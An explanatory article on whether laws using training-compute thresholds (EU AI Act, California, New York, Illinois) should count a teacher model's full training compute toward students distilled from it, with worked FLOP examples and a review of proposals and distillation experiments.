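# Counting a teacher model's full training compute toward the models distilled from it

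## What are distillation and training compute?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several AI laws use this number to decide which models they cover. Above a set threshold, certain duties apply to the developer, or the law presumes that they do. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more expensive. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability even if its own training compute is far below the threshold. Full inheritance is a rule meant to address this by counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, as well as the student's own.

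### Training and the FLOP

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training repeats one cycle many times. The computer runs some text through the model (the forward pass), compares the probabilities with the actual next token, works back through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Developers first do this on a huge, varied body of text in pre-training. In post-training, they refine the model on smaller sets of examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

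A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The FLOP count is the total number of operations, whereas FLOP per second is the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, that one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Real chips run below their peak speed, so estimating the total means multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached.

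A second method needs no record of chip hours. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, for 2 operations, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, for 4 more. The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those the full P overestimates the compute.

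One of the Commission's examples is a model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 1.54 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12, or about 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP. Model size alone is a poor guide to training compute. Another of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. These figures are approximate, and the Commission accepts any method that a provider judges accurate to within 30%.

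### Why laws set thresholds in FLOP

A regulator who wants to examine the most capable models before the public gets them needs a measure that is available before release. Training compute is available early because a developer has to plan how many chips to run and for how long, and can calculate it before the run begins. Benchmark scores come later, and user numbers later still. Others can check training compute afterwards. For example, a company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model.

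Training compute also has some connection to the law's aims. When developers increase compute along with parameters and data, the model's error on unseen text falls in a regular pattern called a scaling law. Ability at real tasks tends to rise too, though less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms.

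Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to evade because, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute will generally end up with a weaker model. Distillation challenges that condition because much of what the student can do depends on computation done earlier for a different model.

Hardly anyone defends the threshold as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler want it to be a first filter that triggers notification and testing, with the test results deciding what safeguards a developer needs. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, is more critical in an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute, and the essay argues that the total has become a worse guide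 to ability as developers have come to rely on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The essay still supports using compute to pick out which models deserve a closer look, which is roughly Heim and Koessler's position.

These are the main thresholds in current law, as of October 2026:

| Training compute above | Law | Effect of crossing | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
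| 10^23 FLOP | EU, Commission guidelines on the AI Act | Indicates a general-purpose AI model, if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text | 2 August 2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, AI Act, Article 51(2) | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| 10^26 operations | California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The model is a "frontier model" | 1 January 2026 |
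| 10^26 operations | New York, RAISE Act | The same | 1 January 2027 |
| 10^26 operations | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same | 1 January 2027, with the main duties from 1 January 2028 |

Of the two EU thresholds, only 10^25 is in the Act itself. A provider whose model crosses it must notify the Commission but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The 10^23 threshold comes from the guidelines, which do not bind providers, and a model below it can still count as general-purpose if it is capable enough across many tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, fines for breaches became possible on 2 August 2026.

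The three state laws share one definition almost word for word. It appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the 2026 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports the same 10^26 threshold for the signed Illinois law in its client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only California's is in force so far. A 2023 federal order also used 10^26 until President Trump revoked it.

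Any of these numbers may change. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold when changes in technology make it necessary. In California, recommendations on whether to update the definition of a frontier model are due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

### Distillation in its two forms

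The older form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Suppose the training text contains the words "she locked the gate". Ordinary training adjusts the model to make "gate" more likely after "she locked the". In distillation, the developer first runs the teacher on the same words, and the teacher might give 60% to "door", 15% to "gate", 10% to "car" and small amounts to thousands of other tokens. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to move its probabilities toward that whole list. The teacher's parameters normally don't change.

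Let q(k) be the probability that the student gives to token k, and p(k) the teacher's. Each model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, a term often used in accounts of distillation. Ordinary training minimises −log q(y), where y is the token that actually came next. Distillation minimises −Σ p(k) log q(k), summed over every token in the vocabulary. The teacher's probabilities give the student far more information at each position in the text than a single right answer would, which helps to explain why a student can learn with less training of its own.

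In the other form, the student trains on text that the teacher has generated. The developer sends the teacher prompts, saves the replies, usually throws out the bad ones, and trains the student on the rest as if it were any other text. Training data produced by a model is called synthetic data. If y is a token drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, the average of −log q(y) over many draws approaches −Σ p(k) log q(k), so training on unfiltered teacher text is a noisy version of matching probabilities, as in the first form. With filtering, the two are no longer equivalent, generally on purpose. For example, a developer who keeps only the correct solutions to a set of mathematics problems gives the student better examples than the teacher produces on average.

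Matching the teacher's probabilities requires its full output at every position, so this method mostly suits developers who hold the teacher's weights. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta, which distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Training on text the teacher generates requires only the ability to send prompts and keep the answers. An outside firm can do this with a rival's product, and may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

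Epoch AI uses "knowledge distillation" only for the first form and treats synthetic data as a related practice. New York's original RAISE Act, which the 2026 text replaced, used the term for both. According to a client alert on JD Supra, its definition covered using a larger model "or the output therefrom" to train a smaller one. The broader sense is more useful for counting compute, because in both forms a large earlier training run shapes the student through the teacher's outputs.

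Some cases are less clear. A student can have several teachers, or a model can be its own teacher (self-distillation). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had models generate whole practice environments for post-training its Kimi K2 model, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to grade and filter text that people wrote. Whether a model used only this way is a teacher depends on how a rule defines the word.

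Fine-tuning differs from distillation, although developers often combine the two. Fine-tuning continues training a model's existing weights on new data. The result is a changed copy of the original, and the original run largely determined its parameters, so it is natural to count that run. The state laws do so explicitly. A distilled student need not contain any of its teacher's parameters. It may start from random numbers and receive nothing from the teacher except its outputs. A developer can also fine-tune one company's open model on text from another company's model, in which case the first model supplies the starting weights and the second is the teacher.

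### Where the computation goes

Epoch AI counts three uses of compute in distillation: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce the outputs the student trains on (generation compute), and updating the student's parameters (the student's own compute).

In a hypothetical example, the teacher is a dense model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The student has 10 billion parameters and trains once on 2 trillion tokens, all of which the teacher generated.

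- Teacher's training: 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Generation compute: 2 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The factor is 2 here because producing text takes only forward passes.
- Student's own compute: 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

In this example, generation uses 33 times as much compute as the student's own training. Dividing the two formulas shows that, if the student sees each generated token once, generation compute is larger whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student. Training on the same text several times raises the student's own compute without changing generation compute. A developer who keeps only one output in ten needs ten times the generation compute for the same amount of training data.

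Most student models also train on a lot of ordinary text, so generating synthetic data takes a smaller share of the compute. For phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Epoch AI estimates that synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. Epoch considers phi-4 an extreme case because so much of its data was synthetic.

In the invented case, the student's own compute is just above the EU's 10^23 threshold. Adding the compute used for generation brings the total to about 4.1 × 10^24, less than half the 10^25 threshold for the presumption of systemic risk. The teacher's training run used a thousand times as much compute as the student's own, and it is the only one of the three amounts that exceeds 10^25 or 10^26.

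## What does the full-inheritance rule count?

Full inheritance adds all three amounts together. For a student S that learns from a teacher T, the rule is:

count(S) = own compute of S + generation compute for S + count(T)

The last term is T's count, which is calculated with the same formula. If T had no teacher, its count is its own training compute. If T was distilled from an earlier model, T's count includes that model's count, and so on back to a model without a teacher. If a student has several teachers, its count includes a generation term and a teacher's count for each one.

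The full-inheritance rule needs an exception for self-distillation. When a model trains on text that it wrote at an earlier stage, its own total already includes the compute used to make it a capable teacher, so applying the formula unchanged would count that compute twice.

### A worked example

Suppose T took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, had no teacher, and uses 10^11 parameters on each token. S has 3 × 10^9 parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens. T generated 10^12 of those tokens, or one in ten, and people wrote the rest.

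- S's own compute: 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Generation compute: 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- T's count: 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

S's count then depends on which of these a rule includes:

| What the rule includes | S's count (FLOP) | Thresholds below that count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own compute only | 1.8 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Own and generation compute | 3.8 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Full inheritance | 5.038 × 10^25 | 10^23 and 10^25 |

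The customary method gives the smallest figure. Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute by adding pre-training and post-training compute and leaving out synthetic data generation, which gives 1.8 × 10^23 for S. Full inheritance gives a figure 280 times larger, which is well over the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk but only half of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

T's training makes up more than 99% of the full count, so S's design hardly affects it. Halving S's parameters would lower the count by less than 0.2%. The method of distillation makes little difference either. If S learned by matching T's probabilities on all 10^13 tokens, T would have to process every one of them, and generation compute would rise to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The count of own and generation compute would rise almost sixfold, to 2.18 × 10^24 FLOP, but the full count would grow by less than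 4%. An error in the figure for T, however, would change the full count for S by almost the same percentage.

### How far back the count goes

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, states the full-inheritance rule plainly in the appendixes to his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In his definition, a distilled model's training compute includes the compute used to train both that model and the larger model that supplied its synthetic data or other training input.

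This follows from a broader definition. Aguirre defines a model's training compute as the sum of everything in its compute causal graph, which contains every earlier computation that could have changed the model's output by producing a different result. T's training belongs in S's graph because different parameters in T would have produced different text for S to learn from. The definition excludes a computation only when there is a clear reason to believe it had no effect.

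The tracing has to stop somewhere, or a model trained on web pages would inherit the compute of every word processor and search engine that the writers had used. Aguirre stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input, but he gives no measure of "significant". If S's developer hired people to correct T's text before training, T's whole 5 × 10^25 FLOP would either count toward S or not, depending on how heavily those people edited.

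David A. Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, chose a date as the stopping point. His 2023 proposal, listed under his name on the Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page, aims to prevent a "lab leak", meaning an accident while a model is still in training. Above a lower limit, government inspectors would oversee the run as it happened. Above a higher limit, a developer would need the agreement of most of an international expert board and of every country that had signed up to the rules.

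To see where a run falls, the developer adds up all the computation in its history back to before September 2021. That includes the computation behind any base model whose weights the run continues to train and any model that "may have been used to generate some of the training data". The developer then does the same for the inputs of those models, and so on back. Under a safe harbour, the developer can stop tracing at a run that starts only from random numbers and data that provably existed before September 2021.

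S does not qualify, because T's text is newer than that. Hardly any current model would qualify, even without a deliberate teacher. Web text collected since ChatGPT was released in late 2022 contains a good deal of chatbot output, and under the wording "may have", the developer would have to show that none of it got into the training data. By October 2026, a developer relying on the safe harbour could use only data more than five years old.

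Dalrymple also weights operations by numerical precision, from 0.7 for a multiplication in a 4-bit format to 1.33 for one in a 64-bit format. If his weight of 1.2 for 16-bit numbers applied to all of T's training, the 5 × 10^25 FLOP that S inherits would become 6 × 10^25. The European Commission counts every operation equally. Weighting changes the total much less than including or excluding T does, but a shared threshold would need one convention.

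### Whether it matters who trained the teacher

Aguirre and Dalrymple both base the count on the model's history, so it doesn't matter whether S's developer owns T. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) bases it on the developer's project instead. The first of its seven principles is to count all the cost and compute that a project expends, including what the developer spent on teachers before training the final model. The paper excludes compute behind open resources that already existed, as well as activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.

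If one company trains T and then uses it to train S, the principle gives the same result as full inheritance, 5.038 × 10^25. The case is harder when an outside firm pays to send prompts to T and trains S on the replies. Casper, Bailey and Schreier discuss purchases and outside queries, and allow developers to estimate the compute behind queries to closed systems, but leave it unclear whether the queried model's training compute also counts.

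On a narrow reading, T's training compute does not count toward S. The outside firm paid for answers, which the provider's chips used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to produce. The firm's project used no compute to train T, which the provider had already trained for its own reasons. S would count as 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The provision for estimating queries fits this reading, since it suggests that the rule is meant to count the compute of the queries.

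On a wide reading, the teacher's training counts because the principle covers everything upstream and the exception covers only open resources, and a model behind a paid service isn't open. This reading also avoids an odd result of the narrow one, under which two identical students trained on identical text would have counts that differ by a factor of about 130, depending only on who trained T. An outside firm could then make a model that the teacher's own developer could not make without crossing a threshold.

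The wide reading can be hard to apply, though, because the provider may not want to tell the outside firm how much compute went into T. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would accept reasonable estimates, but an outsider would struggle to get within 30% of the true figure, the accuracy the Commission asks of a developer estimating its own model's compute.

The ambiguity matters less if the measure is money. The price of a query normally helps to repay the cost of training, so a firm that adds up its bills already includes a small part of what T cost. Its FLOP total includes no such share of T's training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier want separate thresholds for cost and compute, which could give quite different answers for a student trained on paid queries.

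### Covering the student without adding the teacher's compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest two ways a law could also cover S without changing how compute is counted.

One is to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute, and whether or not the developer ever released the teacher. For S this has the same effect as full inheritance. T is above 10^25 and below 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's duties would apply and the American ones would not. The results differ when only the teachers' combined compute is above the threshold. A student with two teachers of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each would inherit 1.2 × 10^26 under full inheritance, but would not be covered under this rule because neither teacher is above 10^26. The advantage of this rule is that a developer only needs to know whether a teacher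 is above the threshold, so a public list of covered models would be enough.

The other suggestion is to lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it reduces compute by a factor of up to about ten, so the EU's threshold would fall to 10^24 FLOP and the American one to 10^25. S would be below both, even with generation compute included, because T took more than 250 times as much compute as S's own training. A tenfold reduction covers students that are already fairly close to the threshold.

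The figure of ten is also rough. One of the paper's examples is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Another, MiniMA, distilled from a version of Llama 2, took a fiftieth of the compute. Yet in the one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, only a 2.5-fold saving. Some of the other examples compare model sizes instead of training compute. A single discount for all students would be too large for some and far too small for others.

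### Which links count

Any version of full inheritance has to define what makes one model the teacher of another. Copied weights are the easiest case. Aguirre and Dalrymple both count the compute used to create a base model when a developer fine-tunes it, and the Commission counts the compute used to create existing weights when a developer merges them or starts training from them.

There is less agreement about outputs. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) treat the two forms of distillation differently in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state. The second condition covers a teacher's probabilities, which they call soft labels, but not text that a developer could reuse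 to train some other model. Under this rule, S counts as 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP because T gave it text. If T had instead provided probabilities for the same number of tokens, the count would be 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. T's own training doesn't count in either case, because it neither updates S nor depends on S.

The reason for treating the two forms differently is weak in this case. T's probabilities for a fixed piece of text are the same whichever student trains on them, so a developer can store them and reuse them for another student with the same vocabulary, much as it would reuse text. The argument is stronger when the teacher responds to what the student has just written, because those responses depend on the student's current state.

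A full-inheritance rule that copied this distinction would also exempt the outside firms, which generally have only text to train on. It would apply almost entirely to companies distilling their own models.

It is even less clear whether T's training compute counts if T writes nothing itself and only picks which human-written pages S will see, or scores S's answers during reinforcement learning. Under Aguirre's definition it would count, because a different T would have picked different pages or given different scores. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train reward models, which score answers in this way. If a rule treats a score as an output used in training, all of T's training compute counts.

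### Whether a few examples are enough

As written, the formula sets no minimum on how many of S's tokens T must have generated. If T generated only 1,000 of the 10^13 tokens, that would take 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which a single A100 chip at full speed could do in less than a second. S would still inherit 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Dalrymple's wording has the same effect, because it covers any model that may have generated "some" of the data.

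A rule could use cut-offs proposed for other problems. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They calculate that 14.4% more compute reduces a model's error on unseen text by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement distinguishable from chance variation. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of total compute, arguing that estimation methods differ by about that much anyway.

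Whether S falls above or below the cut-offs depends on what the percentage measures. T generated 10% of S's training tokens, which is below both cut-offs. But generating them took 53% of the compute used to make S, excluding T's training, which is far above both. If the total includes T's training, the share falls to 0.4%. A rule with a minimum percentage would therefore have to specify what the percentage measures as well as the number.

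Erben and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 45% to 68%. The extra training took about 2% of the original compute, so it would have fallen below either cut-off. This is a result on one benchmark, and they caution that small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning across subjects that larger ones have. But it suggests that a cut-off based on volume would miss some of the students that gain most from their teachers.

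A minimum solves the problem of stray chatbot text, which nobody can reliably filter out of a web-sized collection. A narrower solution is to count only text that the developer deliberately obtained from a model. The Commission similarly leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data when that data is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. However, a developer could get around such a rule by publishing its teacher's text and then using it as public data.

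### Unfinished teachers and failed runs

Sometimes a teacher is still in training when it teaches. Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" its mid-sized Llama 4 model, Maverick, meaning that teacher and student trained together. Suppose T had used 3 × 10^25 of its eventual 5 × 10^25 FLOP when it wrote the text for S. On Aguirre's definition, S inherits 3 × 10^25, because nothing T learned afterwards could have affected S. If the rule uses T's final count, S inherits 5 × 10^25, and S's developer can't know that figure until T is finished. The earlier figure is the better measure of what S received, but it requires a record of T's compute at the time T wrote the text.

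Developers also abandon runs, and T's 5 × 10^25 FLOP may cover only the last of several attempts. Aguirre leaves out trials that people discarded on their own judgment, which implies that if software tried a hundred settings and picked the best automatically, all hundred would count. The Commission excludes exploratory experiments that improve a model only through lessons people learn from them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier take the stricter position that a project should count all the compute it uses, and they criticise industry guidance that would let developers leave out discarded branches of a training run.

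The choice could decide which laws apply to S. In all three cases that Epoch AI examined in a separate analysis, most spending on compute for research and development went to something other than the final training runs of released models. If the same were true of T's developer, and FLOP were proportional to spending, counting everything would more than double T's 5 × 10^25 FLOP. S would then be above 10^26 and inside the definition in the American state laws. The true increase is probably smaller. Epoch AI points out that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer operations. Some of the research also presumably served models other than T.

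## Why count the teacher's training at all?

Charging S with T's 5 × 10^25 FLOP makes sense only if S's own compute gives a misleading picture of what S can do. Pistillo and Villalobos think it does, and so do Casper, Bailey and Schreier in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for ability.
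2. A student gains ability from its teacher, and the student's own compute doesn't reflect that gain.
3. A count that leaves out the teacher therefore makes the student look weaker than it is.
4. Developers can use the gap to sell capable models that fall below the threshold, so the count should include the teacher's training.

This argument supports adding something to a student's count when it is too low, but not necessarily the teacher's whole run. Suppose S were as capable as an ordinary model that took 10^24 FLOP to train. A count of only S's own compute, 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, would then be nearly six times too low, and the full-inheritance count would be fifty times too high.

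Pistillo and Villalobos quote the term "adjusted compute" from a 2023 Epoch AI article by Matthew Barnett. A model's adjusted compute is the training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. In the example, S's adjusted compute is 10^24 FLOP. For real students, it matters how far adjusted compute exceeds the student's own training compute and how close it comes to the full-inheritance count.

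### A teacher that nobody can buy

Pistillo and Villalobos use the name "Incognito" for a teacher that a developer trains above the threshold and never puts on the market, selling only a student that falls below the threshold. T and S would fit this description if T's developer kept T for internal use and sold S. Customers would then get part of T's ability from a model whose own training and data generation took 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twenty-sixth of the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. Full inheritance puts S at 5.038 × 10^25 FLOP, so keeping T off the market would not keep S below the threshold.

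Harned discusses the same case in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note that the law firm Fenwick published while California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was pending. Harned points out that the EU's AI Act regulates only systems that a company places on the market or puts into service in the EU, so a teacher kept off the EU market would escape it. Harned doubts that this strategy would always work, because Article 51 of the Act also lets regulators identify high-impact models by other technical means, including benchmarks. But a developer with a hidden teacher would still avoid the automatic presumption, and someone would have to notice that the student was unusually capable before those other means could be used.

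Pistillo and Villalobos add that the trick depends on how thoroughly the authorities verify reported compute and whether they look for models that a company never releases. Full inheritance has the same weakness. An inspector who has only S can see that it has 3 billion parameters, but can't tell from its weights that T took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The rule works only if the developer reports the teacher or the authorities find it some other way.

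The gap between counted compute and ability can arise even when a company isn't trying to avoid the threshold. Epoch AI gives the ordinary reason for distilling, which is that smaller models run faster and need less hardware. A company could train a large teacher, find it too expensive to offer to the public, and sell students instead.

Pistillo and Villalobos also worry about a teacher below the threshold. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and wants a better one. Training a new model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would cross the American threshold of 10^26. Using the existing model to teach a new one might give similar ability with another 10^25 FLOP. Under full inheritance, the new model's total would be about 9 × 10^25 FLOP plus the compute for generation, and could easily stay below the threshold.

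This second case depends on students surpassing their teachers. The evidence that Pistillo and Villalobos cite for it comes mostly from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn a task by trial and error. In one experiment, an agent that learned from expert teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps and finished 42.2% ahead of it. Other researchers reused earlier agents and found savings of 10 to 15 times when the new agent only had to match the old one, but 2 to 5 times when it had to do better. The experiments below give mixed results on whether language models behave the same way.

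### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million figure

Casper, Bailey and Schreier call the general problem the distillation loophole. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a widely reported training budget of about $6 million. V3 learned in part from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the company's more powerful reasoning model, and that figure leaves out what R1 cost. They conclude that the project looked far cheaper than it was. They also fault guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for letting developers leave out a teacher's training in the same way.

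V3's training count leaves out the reinforcement learning of the R1 versions that taught it, but the size of this omission is uncertain. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) cites DeepSeek's figures of 2.8 million GPU hours and $5.6 million, and uses standard formulas to estimate V3's training at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. *DeepSeek* (2025) explains that R1 was built on V3's own base model, so V3's count would already include that pre-training. If the R1 versions that taught V3 needed about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, they would add roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP and bring V3's total to about 3.5 × 10^24.

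That is a fifth more than the usual figure and still well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The example shows that a well-known budget can leave out a teacher's compute, but it isn't a case of a developer using a teacher to stay under a threshold. If the project really cost many times $6 million, most of the difference probably lies in experiments and abandoned runs, which Casper, Bailey and Schreier would also count.

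### What students gain in pre-training

People who discuss the loophole often cite DistilBERT, an early distilled language model. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of BERT's training compute. Counting all of BERT's training compute toward DistilBERT seems about right, since a student nearly as good as BERT gets a count slightly above BERT's. But developers now distil into models that are much smaller relative to their teachers.

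The largest controlled study of distillation in pre-training comes mainly from Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only by matching their teachers' probabilities. The researchers measured each model's loss, the average of −log q(y) on text that the model hadn't seen, where a lower figure is better. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%. With some of its detail folded into one factor, m, it is:

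L_S = L_T + m × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants. The term after the plus sign is the extra loss from the student imitating its teacher imperfectly. It shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens, so a student with unlimited size and data would match the teacher's loss.

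The factor m grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could have achieved alone. A better teacher therefore lowers L_T but is harder to imitate. The student benefits until the imitation term starts to grow faster than L_T falls. Beyond that point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap.

The teacher's parameters and training tokens affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T. Two teachers with the same loss would produce equally good students in this experiment, even if one took five times as much compute to train because its developer used a worse recipe. Full inheritance counts the teacher's FLOP, so it would give that teacher's student a much higher count for the same ability.

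Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training at equal compute budgets. If the teacher already exists and its training isn't counted, distillation gives a better student up to some amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up. This supports the claim that a student's own training compute understates its capability. When they included the teacher's training in the budget, ordinary training of a model of the same size always gave a lower loss.

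The second result applies to the full-inheritance count because both include the same three amounts. A student with a full count of C FLOP is weaker than a model of the same size whose own training used C FLOP. Its adjusted compute is therefore below C. This result comes from the fitted formula and concerns loss on ordinary web text, so it may not hold for a student that learns from carefully filtered solutions to hard problems.

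We can estimate how far the adjusted compute falls below C from an experiment by two Princeton researchers, Lu and Liu (2026). In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, they trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, once without a teacher and once with each of 24 teachers. The teachers had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. When it had a teacher, the student learned from a mixture of the actual next token and the teacher's probabilities, and Lu and Liu chose the best mixture for each teacher.

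They report results on 15 benchmarks and on perplexity, a measure that rises with the model's loss. The strongest teacher, with 8 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, averaged 46.6% on the benchmarks. The undistilled student averaged 40.1%. Learning from the strongest teacher improved the student's benchmark results by 2.8% on average, to about 41%, and lowered its perplexity by 4% on text like its training data and by 7% on other text. (These are relative improvements, averaged across tests, so converting them to scores is approximate.)

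Lu and Liu also trained undistilled models with 1.7 billion parameters for longer, which gives a way to estimate adjusted compute. The distilled student did about as well as, or slightly worse than, an undistilled model trained on 80 billion tokens. The 6PD formula then gives:

| Way of counting the student | FLOP | Multiple of own compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own compute (50 billion tokens) | 5.1 × 10^20 | 1 |
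| Rough adjusted compute (80 billion tokens) | 8.2 × 10^20 | 1.6 |
| Full inheritance from the strongest teacher | 1.57 × 10^22 | 31 |

Counting only the student's own training compute gives too low a figure, as the loophole argument predicts, but one much closer to the right figure than the full count. The full count can also rank students in the wrong order. A teacher the same size as the student, trained on 300 billion tokens with about a fifth of the strongest teacher's compute, raised benchmark results by 4.3%. Its student was better than the strongest teacher's student but would get a lower count if students inherited their teachers' full compute.

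Lu and Liu found that weak teachers could also help. Even one with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens improved the student's benchmark results by 1.3%, though it made perplexity slightly worse. A teacher identical to the student in size and training, except for the random seed, improved all three measures. So language models can surpass their teachers, as Pistillo and Villalobos fear, but the gains here are small and far from a tenfold saving.

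### What students gain in reasoning

These pre-training experiments may understate what distillation can do, because developers now often use it after pre-training to pass on a specific skill. In the best-known case, DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, the company further trained open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families on R1's outputs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists Qwen students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on about 800,000 samples, and a Llama student with 8 billion parameters.

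DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the distilled models did better than the original chat versions of the same open models. It also reports that they did better than models of the same size that DeepSeek tried to improve directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher's outputs. The second comparison is more relevant to adjusted compute, because DeepSeek couldn't get the same results at that size by the method that had worked for R1.

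The students used very little additional compute. If the 800,000 samples averaged 10,000 tokens each, which is probably a generous assumption, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Training V3 took an estimated total of nearly two thousand times as much, and R1 took more still. For reasoning, then, the claim that a student's own compute leaves out something important looks quite strong.

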